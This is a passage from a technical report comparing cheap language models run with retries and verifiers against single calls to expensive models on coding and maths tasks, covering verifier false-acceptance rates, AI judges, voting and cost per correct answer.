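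Someone has to know how to divide the task into steps that produce a correct result if each one is done correctly. An edit that uses the wrong time zone would pass a check that each file still compiles, and later edits would build on the mistake. Wei and colleagues call a similar problem "silent semantic drift", in which each action looks reasonable but the agent is no longer doing what the user asked. A good plan therefore has to specify what should be true after each step. A person or an expensive model can write the plan, and some systems that coordinate several coding models keep one in a ledger of subtasks.

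Writing the plan also costs money. For the 200-edit job, the cheap model costs 204 if every edit gets a free check. Without step checks, the better option is the expensive model, which costs 4,886. The difference of 4,682 would pay for about 234 of the expensive model's steps. Planning the edits and writing the checks is worthwhile if it costs less than that difference, or if the shop can reuse the plan on enough similar jobs.

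## What happens when the verifier makes mistakes?

A verifier that accepts wrong answers limits what retrying can achieve. More attempts make the loop more likely to return an answer, but they don't make that answer more likely to be right. If the model is weak enough, its accepted answers are right less often than a strong model's unchecked answers, however many attempts it gets.

The cost calculations so far mostly assumed a perfect verifier. With a faulty one, the shop could accept the hard-coded leap-day patch and get wrong delivery dates again in 2032.

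### The success formula

Let p be the chance that an attempt is correct, τ the chance that the verifier accepts a correct attempt, and f the false acceptance rate. The chance that an attempt is both correct and accepted is

a = τp

and the chance that the verifier accepts it, right or wrong, is

s = τp + f(1 − p)

The loop stops at the first accepted attempt. Within N attempts, it accepts something with probability 1 − (1 − s)^N. Because the attempts are independent, the accepted one is correct with probability a/s, whether it came first or fiftieth. The chance of ending with a correct answer is the product of the two:

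S_N = (a/s)(1 − (1 − s)^N)

Iyengar (2026) proves in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* that the same formula holds if the loop makes all N attempts and picks one of the accepted answers at random. As N grows, the second factor approaches 1 and S_N approaches a/s, the precision ceiling.

Suppose a weak model succeeds on 5% of attempts, and the verifier accepts every correct answer and 2% of wrong ones. Then a = 0.05 and s = 0.05 + 0.02 × 0.95 = 0.069, so the ceiling is 0.05/0.069, or about 72%.

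| Attempts allowed | Correct answer | Wrong answer accepted | Nothing accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.0% | 1.9% | 93.1% |
| 10 | 37.0% | 14.1% | 48.9% |
| 50 | 70.4% | 26.8% | 2.8% |
| 100 | 72.4% | 27.5% | 0.1% |

A single unchecked run of a strong model that succeeds 80% of the time beats this loop. Even with a 2% false acceptance rate, the verifier has many chances to make a mistake, because the weak model produces 19 wrong answers for every right one. Halving the false acceptance rate would raise the ceiling to 84%, and doubling the weak model's success rate would raise it to 85%.

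Verifiers sometimes reject correct answers too. If a proof checker or other exact check does this, for example because it runs out of time, the loop only needs more attempts. But if the verifier also accepts wrong answers, each rejected correct answer gives a wrong one another chance to pass. In the example, rejecting half of all correct answers would lower the ceiling from 72% to 57%.

Cost per verified success can hide a verifier's mistakes because it counts every accepted answer, right or wrong. At six cents per attempt and check, the weak model costs $1.20 per accepted answer with a perfect verifier and $0.87 with the faulty one, because 28% of the answers the faulty one accepts are wrong. The cost per correct answer, (c + v)/a, is $1.20 with either verifier. Anyone comparing models with an imperfect verifier should use cost per correct answer and report the precision next to it.

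### Blind spots become wrong answers

The 72% ceiling assumes that every task has a 5% success rate. The average is still 5% if the model succeeds on 10% of attempts at half of the tasks and never at the other half. But the ceiling then falls to 42%, because every accepted answer on the tasks it can't solve is wrong.

With a perfect verifier, the loop runs out of budget on a task the model cannot solve, and the script can then escalate the task. But if the verifier accepts 2% of wrong answers, 100 attempts at such a task have an 87% chance of producing a wrong answer that is accepted and never escalated. With four attempts, the chance is only 8%. A low limit on attempts therefore reduces wrong answers as well as cost.

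### Measurements on small programs

Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) argue in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* that faulty tests limit resampling. They used the Codex problems, known as HumanEval, and a second set of simple programming tasks called MBPP. Other researchers had written much larger test suites for both, called HumanEval+ and MBPP+. The original tests served as the verifier, and a program counted as correct only if it also passed the larger suite. Each model wrote at least 200 programs per HumanEval problem and 50 per MBPP problem.

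One problem was to write a function that returns only the positive numbers in a list. CodeGen-6B, a small model from 2022, wrote a function that also rounded each number down to an integer. The function passed the original tests because they contained only integers. It failed the larger suite, which included 0.5 and 2.5.

The weaker a model was on single attempts, the more often its accepted programs were wrong. Several models had a precision ceiling below GPT-4o's success rate on a single attempt, so they could not have matched GPT-4o even with unlimited free attempts. Stroebl and colleagues state the condition generally. A weak model can never catch up if

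P(strong model correct) > P(weak model correct, given that its answer passed)

Most of the effect came from coding problems with poor tests. On 70 of 150 HumanEval problems and 128 of 321 MBPP problems, fewer than 90% of accepted programs were correct. A team with thorough tests could see a much smaller effect. The study used human-written tests, and model-written tests could accept wrong programs more often or reject correct ones.

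Wrong programs that the verifier accepted were also harder to read. They broke the prompt's naming, line-length and commenting rules more often than correct programs did. Reviewers of accepted patches might be able to use untidy code as a weak warning sign.

### When another attempt does more harm than good

An accepted wrong answer is often worse than no answer, because someone may rely on it. Stroebl and colleagues gave 1 point for a correct program, 0 for failing to find a passing program, and a penalty of 0, 1, 2, 4 or 8 points for accepting a wrong one. They looked for the number of attempts that gave the highest average score, treating computation as free.

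The best number of attempts was often below ten. *Inference Scaling fLaws* (2024), an earlier version of the paper, reports that it was five or fewer for all four Llama 3.1 and Code Llama models when the penalty for a wrong program was four times the reward for a correct one. When the penalty was high enough, the best number was zero.

The same version gives a simple model that explains this, with figures measured for Llama 3.1 8B. The model treats 58% of problems as easy, with an 87% success rate, and 42% as hard, with a 13% success rate. The tests accept every correct program and a quarter of wrong ones. From these figures, one can calculate how often the loop ends at each attempt:

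| Attempt | Ends with a correct program | Ends with a wrong program |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 55.9% | 11.0% |
| 2 | 8.5% | 6.1% |
| 3 | 2.8% | 3.9% |
| 4 | 1.6% | 2.5% |

Later attempts go mainly to hard problems, where wrong programs are common. If a wrong program does as much harm as a correct one does good, the loop should stop after two attempts. If the harm is twice the good, it should stop after one. If the harm is ten times the good, even the first attempt isn't worth making.

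The best limit on attempts still has to be measured for each model. For the Code Llama and Command models, the share of wrong programs rose much more slowly with extra attempts, and the best limits were much higher when the penalty was low. Stroebl and colleagues couldn't find an intuitive reason for this.

### Strong models make more convincing mistakes

Iyengar's reanalysis of the same programs seems to show the opposite. The original HumanEval tests accepted 1.5% of wrong programs from Vicuna-7B, a weak model, and 31% of wrong programs from GPT-4o. Across 17 models, the false acceptance rate had an almost perfect positive correlation with the success rate. But the accepted programs from weaker models were still wrong more often.

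Both findings can be true because they use different denominators. The false acceptance rate is a share of all wrong programs, while Stroebl and colleagues measured wrong programs as a share of accepted ones. If the verifier accepts every correct program, that share is

f(1 − p) / (p + f(1 − p))

Suppose the weak model succeeds 10% of the time and the strong one 85%. These success rates are invented, but the false acceptance rates are measured. Out of 1,000 programs, the weak model writes 900 wrong ones, and about 14 of them pass along with the 100 correct ones. The strong model writes 150 wrong ones, and about 47 of them pass along with the 850 correct ones. About 12% of the weak model's accepted programs are therefore wrong, compared with about 5% of the strong model's. The strong model's wrong programs are about 20 times as likely to pass, but it writes far fewer of them for each correct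 program.

AI judges also have trouble detecting strong models' mistakes. Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Variation in Verification*, had 15 models judge each other's answers without an answer key. On mathematics problems, Qwen2.5-72B rejected 68% of the wrong solutions from Llama-3.1-8B but only 17% of those from the stronger Qwen3-32B. They compared the models on problems that all of them had got wrong at least once, so the gap isn't simply due to strong models failing only on hard problems. Weak models more often contradicted themselves or made basic arithmetic errors, while strong models tended to make one early mistake, such as missing a case, and then reason consistently from it.

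If a verifier gives a score, adjusting its threshold can remove some of this effect. Iyengar studied 19 reward models, which are models trained to score answers. At a fixed threshold, 16 of them accepted wrong answers from Llama-3.1-70B more often than wrong answers from the 8B version. That number fell to 9 when Iyengar reset the threshold for each generator so that 90% of its correct answers passed. A test suite has no such threshold. With either kind of verifier, a team that changes its generator should measure the false acceptance rate again.

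### Why asking more AI judges may not help

An AI judge can accept wrong answers and reject correct ones. Zhou and colleagues found that judges recognized correct answers less often on hard problems. Judges tend to work out their own solution and compare it with the answer, so they may reject a correct answer when their own solution is wrong. On hard problems, this kind of mistake appeared in 39.1% of the cases where GPT-4o rejected a correct answer. Hard problems can therefore lower the precision ceiling in two ways, because the generator produces fewer correct answers and the judge rejects a larger share of them.

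Asking several judges and taking a majority vote helps if their mistakes are independent, but often they aren't. Iyengar examined eight AI judges' verdicts on 11,015 wrong answers to competition mathematics problems from the MATH-500 set. A third of these answers were accepted by at least six of the eight judges.

A majority vote among judges reinforces the verdict most of them would give, even when that verdict is wrong. Suppose each judge has a 75% chance of accepting any given answer in one group, which makes up 60% of wrong answers, and a 5% chance for the other 40%. A single judge accepts 47% of wrong answers on average. A vote among a very large number of judges accepts 60%, because it accepts every answer that most judges would accept. If every judge accepts the same 90% of correct answers and rejects the rest, voting doesn't increase the share of correct answers accepted. For a generator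 that succeeds 40% of the time, voting therefore lowers the precision ceiling from 56% to 50%.

A vote of k judges lowers the ceiling on a task exactly when

F_k / F_1 > T_k / T_1

where F_k is the chance that the vote accepts a wrong answer and T_k the chance that it accepts a correct one. The vote may accept more wrong answers than one judge does and still raise the ceiling, provided that its acceptance of correct answers grows by a larger factor.

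Iyengar tested this with votes of nine, drawing a judge at random from the eight each time:

| | MATH-500 (mathematics) | GPQA (graduate-level science) |
|---|---|---|
| Change in acceptance of wrong answers | 5% higher | 25% lower |
| Change in acceptance of correct answers | 3% higher | 7% higher |
| Average precision ceiling, one call to nine | 72% to 72% | 57% to 64% |
| Change in final success with 64 attempts | almost none | +4.8 points |

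Nine judge calls lowered the ceiling on 61% of MATH-500 tasks, where the extra judging was wasted money, but raised it on 86% of GPQA tasks. The number of judges was the same in both cases, so a team needs to check some verdicts on its own tasks against known answers to tell whether extra judging will help.

### Planning from a labelled pilot

Iyengar's method, SPLIT, uses such a pilot to divide a budget between attempts, models and checks. It takes a sample of tasks with several attempts at each, the verifier's verdicts and the true results. It then estimates how success rates vary between tasks, how often two generators fail on the same tasks, and how strongly repeated verdicts agree. SPLIT puts these estimates into the success formula for each possible plan and picks the plan with the highest predicted success.

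The study covered seven sets of tasks in mathematics, science, programming and software repair, using published results from 26 models and 175 software agents. Many of the generators, including Vicuna-7B, CodeGen-6B, Llama 3 and GPT-4o, date from 2024 or earlier. Their error rates probably don't carry over to current models, so the study's formula and method are more useful today than its numbers.

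In the main tests, SPLIT learned from half of the tasks, usually with 32 attempts at each, and chose plans for the other half. The table shows how many percentage points each rule's success rate fell below that of the best plan in hindsight. The price of an attempt was based on the model's number of parameters. The simulated verifier accepted 90% of correct answers and an average of 10% of wrong ones.

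| Rule | MATH, simulated verifier | CodeContests, simulated verifier | CodeContests, real tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| SPLIT | 0.54 | 0.82 | 0.62 |
| Use the strongest model | 12.35 | 0.99 | 0.94 |
| Mix all models equally | 16.73 | 3.62 | 2.33 |
| Use the most accurate model per unit of cost | 19.81 | 5.31 | 3.74 |

"Use the strongest model" did badly on MATH because some budgets were too small for even one attempt by Llama-3-70B. In those cases the rule submitted nothing, while SPLIT ran three attempts by the 8B model and solved 36% of the problems. At large budgets, the strongest model was close to the best choice. On the programming contests with real tests, the difference between it and SPLIT could have been due to chance. The 12-point loss is therefore a reason to be wary of the rule when budgets are very tight, but only weak evidence against strong models in general.

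Choosing the model that is most accurate per unit of cost relies on average success rates, so it can favor a cheap model that never solves most of the tasks. This rule also doesn't account for wrong answers that the verifier accepts. On the programming contests, it was the best rule when all models cost the same per token, but it lost 3.3 to 4.7 points under every other pricing scheme Iyengar tried.

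Correlated errors affected the choice of plan as well as the forecasts. When a version of SPLIT assumed that errors were independent, its loss on MATH rose from 0.54 to 1.69 points. Mixing Llama-3-8B and Gemma-7B on MATH produced a gain of 1.6 points, compared with 2.4 predicted by SPLIT and 5 predicted by assuming independence.

How strict a verifier should be also depends on the number of attempts. On a set of software repair tasks, an agent fixed 32.5% of issues with one attempt and no check. Adding an AI judge that rejected patches scoring below 0.5 reduced this to 25.1%, because the judge rejected some correct patches and the agent had no second attempt. SPLIT used no judge for one attempt, a lenient threshold for two and a stricter one for four or more. With two or more attempts, submitting the highest-scoring patch worked better than any of the fixed thresholds tested. The next section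 covers systems that compare patches directly.

Picking the highest-scoring answer also limits the success rate. As the number of attempts grows, the success rate approaches the precision of the very highest-scoring answers, which may be higher or lower than the precision of accepted answers overall. It can also fall as attempts are added, as it did with the judge that Cobbe and colleagues trained.

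SPLIT is less impressive at forecasting results than at choosing plans. Choosing is easier because an error that affects all plans equally doesn't change their ranking. With the simulated verifier, SPLIT predicted success at up to 8,192 attempts with an average error of 1.9 points, compared with 7.6 for a power law, which has no ceiling. With real tests on the programming contests, the average error was 2.1 points for SPLIT and 2.8 for the power law. The power law was slightly better at predicting coverage.

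The pilot also takes work, because someone has to check 2,048 answers per model (32 attempts at each of 64 MATH problems). An answer key makes this easy, but the shop would need a better test suite or many hours of review. Iyengar also found that every forecasting method failed badly when a small pilot used much older systems than the ones it had to predict. A team that changes models often would have to keep running new pilots.

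### Combining weak verifiers

Giving more weight to reliable judges can work better than a simple vote. *Shrinking the Generation-Verification Gap with Weak Verifiers* (Saad-Falcon, Buchanan and colleagues, 2026) describes Weaver, which was first released in 2025 and combines 33 reward models and AI judges. For each question, Llama 3.3 70B wrote 100 answers and Weaver picked one.

| Method | Average score on four sets of questions |
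|---|---|
| First answer from Llama 3.3 70B | 68.4% |
| Majority vote over 100 answers | 72.2% |
| Plain average of ten leading reward models | 69.1% |
| Weaver | 87.7% |
| One answer from o3-mini, a reasoning model | 86.7% |
| Perfect choice from the 100 answers | 91.9% |

Weaver turns every verifier's score into a decision to accept or reject an answer, and discards verifiers that make either decision far too often. It then estimates the reliability of the rest from how often they agree. If two verifiers err independently, the chance that both accept an answer depends only on their error rates and the share of answers that are correct. Weaver can measure how often each pair agrees, so with enough pairs it can solve for the error rates. It needs correct labels for only about 1% of the questions to estimate the share of correct answers.

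In *Weaver*, a blog post about the system, Saad-Falcon, Buchanan and Chen report that individual verifiers were right 43% to 62% of the time on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions. The verifiers were right 91% of the time when at least 20 of them agreed, and 48% of the time when they split evenly.

The independence assumption is the weak point, because Iyengar found shared mistakes among the judges in Weaver's own published data. When Iyengar picked the answer with the highest published Weaver score, he got 86% to 93% on MATH-500 but only about 43% on GPQA, worse than using a single judge call. Saad-Falcon and colleagues report 72.1% on GPQA Diamond. The two GPQA results don't directly contradict each other, because they used different question sets and versions of Llama, but they suggest that Weaver's success on one set of questions may not carry over to a similar one.

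Matching o3-mini also took a lot of computation. Thirty-three verifiers each scored 100 answers, for up to 3,300 verifier calls per question, while o3-mini answered once. To reduce the computation, Saad-Falcon and colleagues trained a single small verifier with about 400 million parameters to imitate the combined scores. On GPQA Diamond, it kept 98.2% of Weaver's performance and added 0.57% to the computation needed to generate the answers. Total computation per question fell by about 97%, from 35.35 to 1.01 exaFLOPs (an exaFLOP is a billion billion arithmetic operations). The paper also reports a 99.97% reduction, which covers only the checking.

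The remaining cost comes mostly from generating 100 answers with a 70-billion-parameter model, so this could still cost more than one run of a reasoning model. The small verifier's training and test questions also came from the same set, and a team with a different kind of task would probably have to run the full collection first to train its own verifier.

Weaver raised the score of a smaller generator, Llama 3.1 8B, to 70.0% using verifiers of similar size or smaller. That is close to the 71.6% from majority voting with the 70B model, but far below o3-mini.

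### A small generator with a stronger judge

A team can pay for one strong judge instead of many weak ones. Zhou and colleagues had GPT-4o judge answers from models of different sizes and measured the share of accepted answers that were correct. On a group of moderately easy mathematics problems, judging narrowed Gemma2-9B's gap to Gemma2-27B from 10.3 points to 2.5. Across whole sets of problems, it usually closed 30% to 50% of the gap between a weaker and a stronger model.

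A strong judge helped most when the generator had low to moderate ability, because the generator's mistakes were easy to detect and it produced enough correct answers for the judge to keep. A strong judge added little on very easy or very hard problems, or when the generator was already strong. In those cases, Qwen2.5-7B did nearly as well as GPT-4o as a judge, but only because neither helped much.

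A strong judge can cost more than it saves. For example, a judge might cost $0.25 per answer and accept 90% of correct answers and 15% of wrong ones. With this judge, the earlier cheap model ($0.05 per attempt, 20% success) costs $0.30/0.18 = $1.67 per correct accepted answer, and 60% of accepted answers are correct. The earlier expensive model costs $1.00 per attempt and is correct 80% of the time, so it costs $1.25 per correct answer without a judge. The cheap model with the judge would match it on both measures only if the judge cost less than about 17 cents per answer and accepted fewer than 6% of wrong answers.

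A case study by Zhou and colleagues found that a weak generator with a strong judge could match a strong generator while using fewer tokens. This may not cost less overall, because the judge's tokens usually cost more than the weak generator's.

One way to spend less on judging is to use the expensive check only when a cheap judge's result is uncertain. Hajihashemi and Shen (2026) tested this in *Online Verification of Language Model Responses Under Cost Constraints*, with two small Qwen models as judges. The judges cost 10% and 20% as much as the expensive check, which was GPT-4o for two of the four sets of tasks and an exact program for the other two. The system combines the judge's confidence and the agreement among the generator's five answers into a score. It accepts answers with high scores, rejects those with low scores and sends the rest to the expensive check.

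The system also sends a few randomly chosen clear cases to the expensive check. Without these spot checks, a judge that had become too lenient could keep accepting wrong answers undetected. The system uses the results to adjust the thresholds and to determine which small judge is the better value.

With only one small judge and a simpler, earlier method, the system accepted between 20% and 84% of wrong answers in almost every test, even though it sent some answers to the expensive check. With both judges and the new method, it accepted between 14% and 20% of wrong answers, at an average cost of 0.26 to 0.37 units per answer.

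Whether a 20% false acceptance rate is good enough depends on how often the generator is right. If the verifier also rejects 20% of correct answers, about 90% of accepted answers are correct when the generator succeeds 70% of the time, but only 17% are correct when it succeeds 5% of the time.

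## What do direct comparisons on software tasks show?

In direct comparisons on software tasks, cheap models with extra attempts have often matched expensive models on accuracy, with cost savings ranging from nothing to about 90%. In most of these comparisons, only the cheap model got extra attempts. When both models ran under the same conditions, the cheap one still cost far less but usually solved no more tasks than the expensive one, and often solved fewer.

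Brown and colleagues compared cheap and expensive models in 2024, using the benchmark's hidden tests to identify correct patches. A programmer fixing a new bug often has no such tests and needs another way to choose among the patches.

### Choosing a patch without the hidden tests

Sunkaraneni and colleagues tested a system that generates several patches for a task and picks one. They used the 500 software tasks in SWE-bench Verified, which grades each patch with tests the model never sees. GPT-5.4 nano, a very cheap OpenAI model, solved 67.0% of the tasks with one attempt. When it made eight independent attempts at each task, at least one was correct on 79.0% of them. The system then chose one patch per task without access to the hidden tests, and the chosen patches solved 76.4%.

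GPT-5.4 nano also chose among the patches, in two stages. In the first, it acted as a critic, reading the problem description and one patch and predicting whether the patched code would pass the failing test without breaking anything else. Each patch got five of these votes, and the system dropped any patch with no yes votes.

In the second stage, the model reads the description and compares two of the remaining patches. It is prompted to diagnose the problem, list what each patch changes and note any side effects before it names a winner or a tie. The system compares every pair of patches in both orders and counts a win only if the same patch wins both times, because AI judges can favor whichever answer comes first. It then submits the patch with the most wins.

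Neither judge runs the code, which is a weakness, but reading a patch can sometimes reveal a problem that tests miss. For example, a comparator could reject the hard-coded leap-day patch even though it passes the shop's tests.

In theory, the comparator only has to be slightly better than chance. Suppose it picks the correct patch from a correct and an incorrect one with probability ½ + σ. If the system takes a majority vote of r independent comparisons, the vote picks the wrong patch with probability at most

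e^(−2rσ²)

The chance of a wrong choice shrinks towards zero as the number of votes, r, grows, even when σ is very small, but it can take a lot of votes. When Qwen3.6-27B compared patches using only the description and the code changes, σ was 0.04. It would take several hundred independent votes to make the right choice 95% of the time with that σ.

Repeated votes by one model aren't independent either. With GPT-5.4 nano, the share of tasks solved was 76.2% with three votes per pair and 75.9% with fifteen, which raised the total cost by two thirds. Giving the comparator better information helped more than adding votes. In a separate test, letting Qwen3.6-27B's comparator consult the project's other files raised σ from 0.04 to 0.09 and the share of tasks solved from 67.0% to 69.6%.

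The method worked less well for some other cheap models. The table shows results with the comparator alone, using three votes per pair. The first column shows the average over all eight attempts, so its figure for GPT-5.4 nano differs slightly from the 67.0% in the separate single-attempt run.

| Model | Average attempt | Patch chosen from eight | At least one correct in eight |
|---|---|---|---|
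| GPT-5.4 nano | 68.4% | 75.7% | 79.0% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 66.4% | 72.3% | 79.2% |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 53.8% | 67.1% | 76.6% |
| Gemma-4-31B | 56.0% | 61.0% | 74.8% |

For Gemma, the comparator did worse than submitting the first patch (61.8% of tasks solved) or the shortest one (62.8%). But submitting the shortest patch solved only 29.4% of tasks with Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, so a selection method that works for one model may not work for another.

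Better selection would have added little for GPT-5.4 nano. The full system failed 118 tasks, and on about 105 of them none of the eight patches was correct.

### The same score at the same price

Generating eight patches with GPT-5.4 nano cost 90 cents per task. Three comparator votes per pair added about 20 cents, for a total of $1.10 and a success rate of 76.2%. The version that reached 76.4% also used five critic votes per patch, which raised the cost to at least $1.25. Claude Opus 4.5, a much more expensive model, has a published result of 76.4% at $1.05 per task. The extra attempts let the cheap model roughly match the expensive one's success rate, but they didn't save money.

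Sunkaraneni and colleagues warn that this isn't a controlled cost comparison, because the two results used different settings, caching and budgets. The costs are close enough that a controlled test could favor either model. Uncontrolled comparisons are a common problem with published coding scores. Marie (2026) complains in *The Era of Agentic Benchmaxxing* that companies often publish scores with very little information about the software, prompts and settings behind them.

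A single attempt by GPT-5.4 nano cost 11 cents, or about 17 cents per solved task. Making eight attempts and selecting among them added about 99 cents per task and raised the success rate by about 8 percentage points, so each additional solved task cost roughly $13. That could be worth paying for an important bug, but it is poor value for routine work.

The saving disappeared mainly because the system ran all eight attempts before choosing one, which added their full cost to every task. With a reliable test suite, a sequential loop could have stopped at the first correct patch. About 68% of tasks would have needed only one attempt, and 21% would have used all eight without success. The average would then be between 2.6 and 3.2 attempts per task, or 29 to 36 cents if failed attempts cost the same as successful ones. The loop would have solved 79.0% of tasks for about a third of the price of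 Opus 4.5.

Even a partial test can replace the AI judges. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B wrote five programs for each of 258 programming contest problems. Choosing a program that passed the public example tests solved 75.2% of the problems, the same as using the judges, and required no extra model calls.

### A manager, workers and public tests

Gao, Khosrowshahi and colleagues (2026) built a loop around public tests of this kind in *GVS5H* ("Gorilla vs. 5 Humans"). One model plays every role, and each call starts with an empty context. The calls share information only through a few files, including a plan, notes and the current program.

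The model first acts as a manager, which reads the problem and writes a short plan with three to six tasks. A worker then lists possible approaches and pitfalls without writing a solution. The manager uses these notes to choose the next task, and a new worker carries it out and updates the program and the notes. The system runs the program on the problem's public examples and gives the manager the result and the first example that failed. The manager can't declare the problem solved while an example is failing. The loop allows up to ten rounds.

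This is a feedback loop, because each worker builds on the files left by earlier ones. It also breaks the problem into parts, which a simple retry doesn't do.

The test used the 100 newest hard problems in LiveCodeBench, a collection of programming contest problems. Hidden tests determined the final grades. Each model made five passes over all 100 problems, with at most 128,000 output tokens per call. The costs below are for one pass at list prices.

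| Model | One call: solved | One call: cost | Loop: solved | Loop: cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 90.4% | $61.11 | not tested | not tested |
| Qwen3.8-Flash-Next | 84.2% | $2.73 | 93.0% | $5.76 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 66.8% | $18.95 | 92.4% | $47.82 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 88.4% | $3.46 | 92.0% | $15.43 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 80.8% | $3.41 | 88.0% | $11.71 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 70.4% | $0.41 | 81.2% | $1.50 |

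Qwen3.8-Flash-Next with the loop solved slightly more problems than Fable 5 for about 9% of the cost. The 2.6-point lead could easily be due to chance, but the data make it unlikely that Flash-Next is clearly worse on problems like these.

Much of the saving came from the cheap models' prices, not from the loop. A single call to DeepSeek V4.1 Flash solved 88.4% of the problems at about 6% of Fable 5's cost. Using that single call instead of the loop would have meant solving two fewer problems in every hundred.

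The loop was still good value for Flash-Next, solving 8.8 more problems per pass for an extra $3.03, or 34 cents per additional problem. Replacing a single Flash-Next call with a single Fable 5 call would have solved 6.2 more problems for an extra $58, or more than $9 each. The loop helped DeepSeek V4.1 Flash less, solving 3.6 more problems at 4.5 times the cost.

Qwen3.8-27B had the largest gain, but it wrote so much reasoning that, despite its low token price, a pass with the loop cost only 22% less than a pass with Fable 5. Gao and colleagues used one hosting service's rate. Some other services charge 28% more, which would remove the saving.

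### Was the comparison with Fable 5 fair?

Fable 5 had only one call per problem, because running it in the loop would have cost too much. The nearest evidence of how it would do in the loop comes from Claude Opus 5, which solved 88% of the problems with one call and 95% with an earlier version of the loop, higher than any cheap model's score. But Opus 5 made only one pass in each condition, and another large model, Kimi K3, scored 86% both with and without the loop.

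With the loop, Fable 5 would probably have overtaken Flash-Next in accuracy, since the difference between them was small and a gain as large as Opus 5's would have been enough. The loop roughly tripled costs on average, so it would also have widened the cost gap by raising Fable 5 to about $180 per pass, around 30 times the cost of Flash-Next with the loop.

The study also doesn't separate the benefit of the loop's organization from the benefit of spending more. Two ordinary calls to Flash-Next would have cost $5.46 per pass, almost as much as the loop. A simple script could have made both calls and submitted a program that passed the public examples. Gao and colleagues didn't test this, so the manager and workers may contribute less than the table suggests.

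The loop could run the public tests for 73 of the 100 problems. On the other 27, the manager had no outside check and had to rely on the workers' reports. The version of the loop that Opus 5 used had no public-test check. Some of the improvement therefore came from planning and fresh starts, and the study doesn't isolate the effect of generating and verifying.

Cut-off answers explain another part of the gain. A single call counted as a failure if the model reached the output limit before writing a program, while the loop could start a new call from the saved notes. Qwen3.8-27B hit the limit in 150 of its 500 single calls, and 35 calls produced no program. The loop solved 28 of those 35 cases, which accounts for 5.6 points of its 25.6-point gain. The model's reasoning sometimes became unstable in long calls, and in one it repeated the same phrase 7,743 times.

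For Flash-Next, leaving out calls that produced no program raises the single-call score from 84.2% to 87.7% and reduces the loop's advantage from 8.8 points to 5.3. Fable 5 produced no program in nine calls, six of which were safety refusals. Leaving out all nine raises its score to 92.1%, less than a point below Flash-Next with the loop. This adjustment slightly favors single calls, because models are more likely to run out of space before finishing on hard problems. Recovering from a cut-off answer is also a real advantage of a loop, although a plain retry could provide some of the same benefit.

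Flash-Next's lead also depends on repairs to the benchmark. Under the original grader, Flash-Next with the loop and Fable 5 both scored 87.4%. Gao and colleagues found that the grader failed correct programs that read their input in a particular way, and that the answer keys for four problems listed only one of several correct answers. Correcting the answer keys helped both models equally. Fixing the input bug was justified, but it accounts for the whole lead, because it added 2.6 points for Flash-Next and nothing for Fable 5, whose programs never read input that way.

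The study is good evidence that a cheap model with a loop can roughly match one call to a much more expensive model on hard contest problems. It doesn't show that the cheap model is better, or that it would still match the expensive model if both had the loop.

### A replication with a newer baseline

In *Is the cheap model good enough?*, Bennett (2026) repeated the comparison with Claude Opus 5.5 in place of Fable 5, running Qwen3.8 Flash in the GVS5H loop and Opus 5.5 as a single call on LiveCodeBench problems. The pass rates were similar, but the loop saved only two cents per solved problem and took a median of 37 minutes, compared with 21 seconds for Opus.

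The loop would be a very bad choice if someone had to wait for the answer. At the average US wage that Sun and colleagues used, 37 minutes of waiting costs about $21, roughly a thousand times what the loop saves. It makes more sense for an overnight job, but even solving a thousand problems that way would save only about $20.

The expensive model had become much cheaper. Opus 5.5 costs $4 per million input tokens and $20 per million output tokens, according to Franzen (2026), *Anthropic releases Claude Opus 5.5, beating Fable 5.1 on key agentic benchmarks*. Fable 5 had cost $10 and $50. In the original study, Fable 5 cost 68 cents per solved problem and Flash-Next with the loop cost 6 cents. At Opus 5.5's prices, the tokens Fable 5 used would have cost about 27 cents per solved problem, so the price cut explains much of the change but not all of it. Anthropic also says that Opus 5.5 uses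 fewer tokens than its predecessor, Opus 5.

Bennett's employer, Arize, sells tools for monitoring and testing AI agents, and the article promotes them. Arize benefits when readers run tests like this one, whichever model wins, so the result has no obvious slant. However, this is a single company's test, run in its own agent, and again only the cheap model got the loop. The test mainly shows that a saving measured against the previous best model can disappear when a cheaper one replaces it.

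### Several cheap runs for finding bugs

The savings were larger on a task made up of many small decisions. *The History Is the Detector*, by Wu, Eykholt and colleagues at IBM Research (2026), describes a system that looks for known kinds of security flaws. Ordinary software first picks out places in a program that might break a rule. A language model then examines small groups of these places and decides whether each one breaks the rule.

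The team compared models on an old version of Pillow, an image-processing library. Every model examined the same 8,115 places with the same instructions. OpenAI's gpt-5-mini, the smallest GPT-5 model in the test, ran ten times, while the larger models ran once each.

| Model | Findings per run | Cost per run |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 125 | $71 |
| gpt-5-mini | 134 (average) | $161 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 121 | $869 |
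| GPT-5.5 | 127 | $900 |

A run with gpt-5-mini cost less than a fifth as much as one with GPT-5.5. gpt-5-mini's input tokens cost a twentieth as much and its output tokens a fifteenth as much, but it used more than twice as many tokens in total. Luna cost even less and reported almost as many findings.

The two models also produced mostly the same findings. One gpt-5-mini run reported 78% of the findings from GPT-5.5. Two gpt-5-mini runs overlapped by 79%, so switching to the more expensive model changed the list about as much as running the cheaper one again. Together, the ten gpt-5-mini runs reported 97% to 99% of the findings from each of GPT-5.5, Sol and Luna.

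Those ten runs cost about $1,610 in total, however, compared with $900 for the single GPT-5.5 run. Five gpt-5-mini runs would cost about $805. On average, five runs reported about 208 different places between them, while the GPT-5.5 run reported 127. Wu and colleagues conclude that repeated cheap runs give broader coverage for the same money.

This is true of the number of places reported, but the repeated runs stopped before validation, when the system tries to confirm each finding by running the program, so the extra findings could be real bugs or false alarms. False alarms were common in the team's scans of 14 other projects, where validation rejected 1,099 of the 2,125 findings it examined. If many of the extra findings are false, the cheaper scan could cost more overall, because checking each finding takes time and computation.

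The comparison also can't show how much a second or third run of GPT-5.5 would have added. Its best evidence comes from single runs, where both models did the same work under the same conditions and the cheaper model produced a similar list for much less money.

### When both models get the same conditions

Three comparisons give a cheap and an expensive model the same software and the same number of attempts. The first compares Luna with Terra in the GVS5H loop. The second uses CWE-bench, the security-repair benchmark, and gives each model four attempts. The third comes from the September report by Ruby on Rails (2026), the project behind a popular framework for building websites. The project ran each model 63 times, without retries, on programming tasks that use the framework.

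| Test | Cheap model | Expensive model | Difference in cost |
|---|---|---|---|
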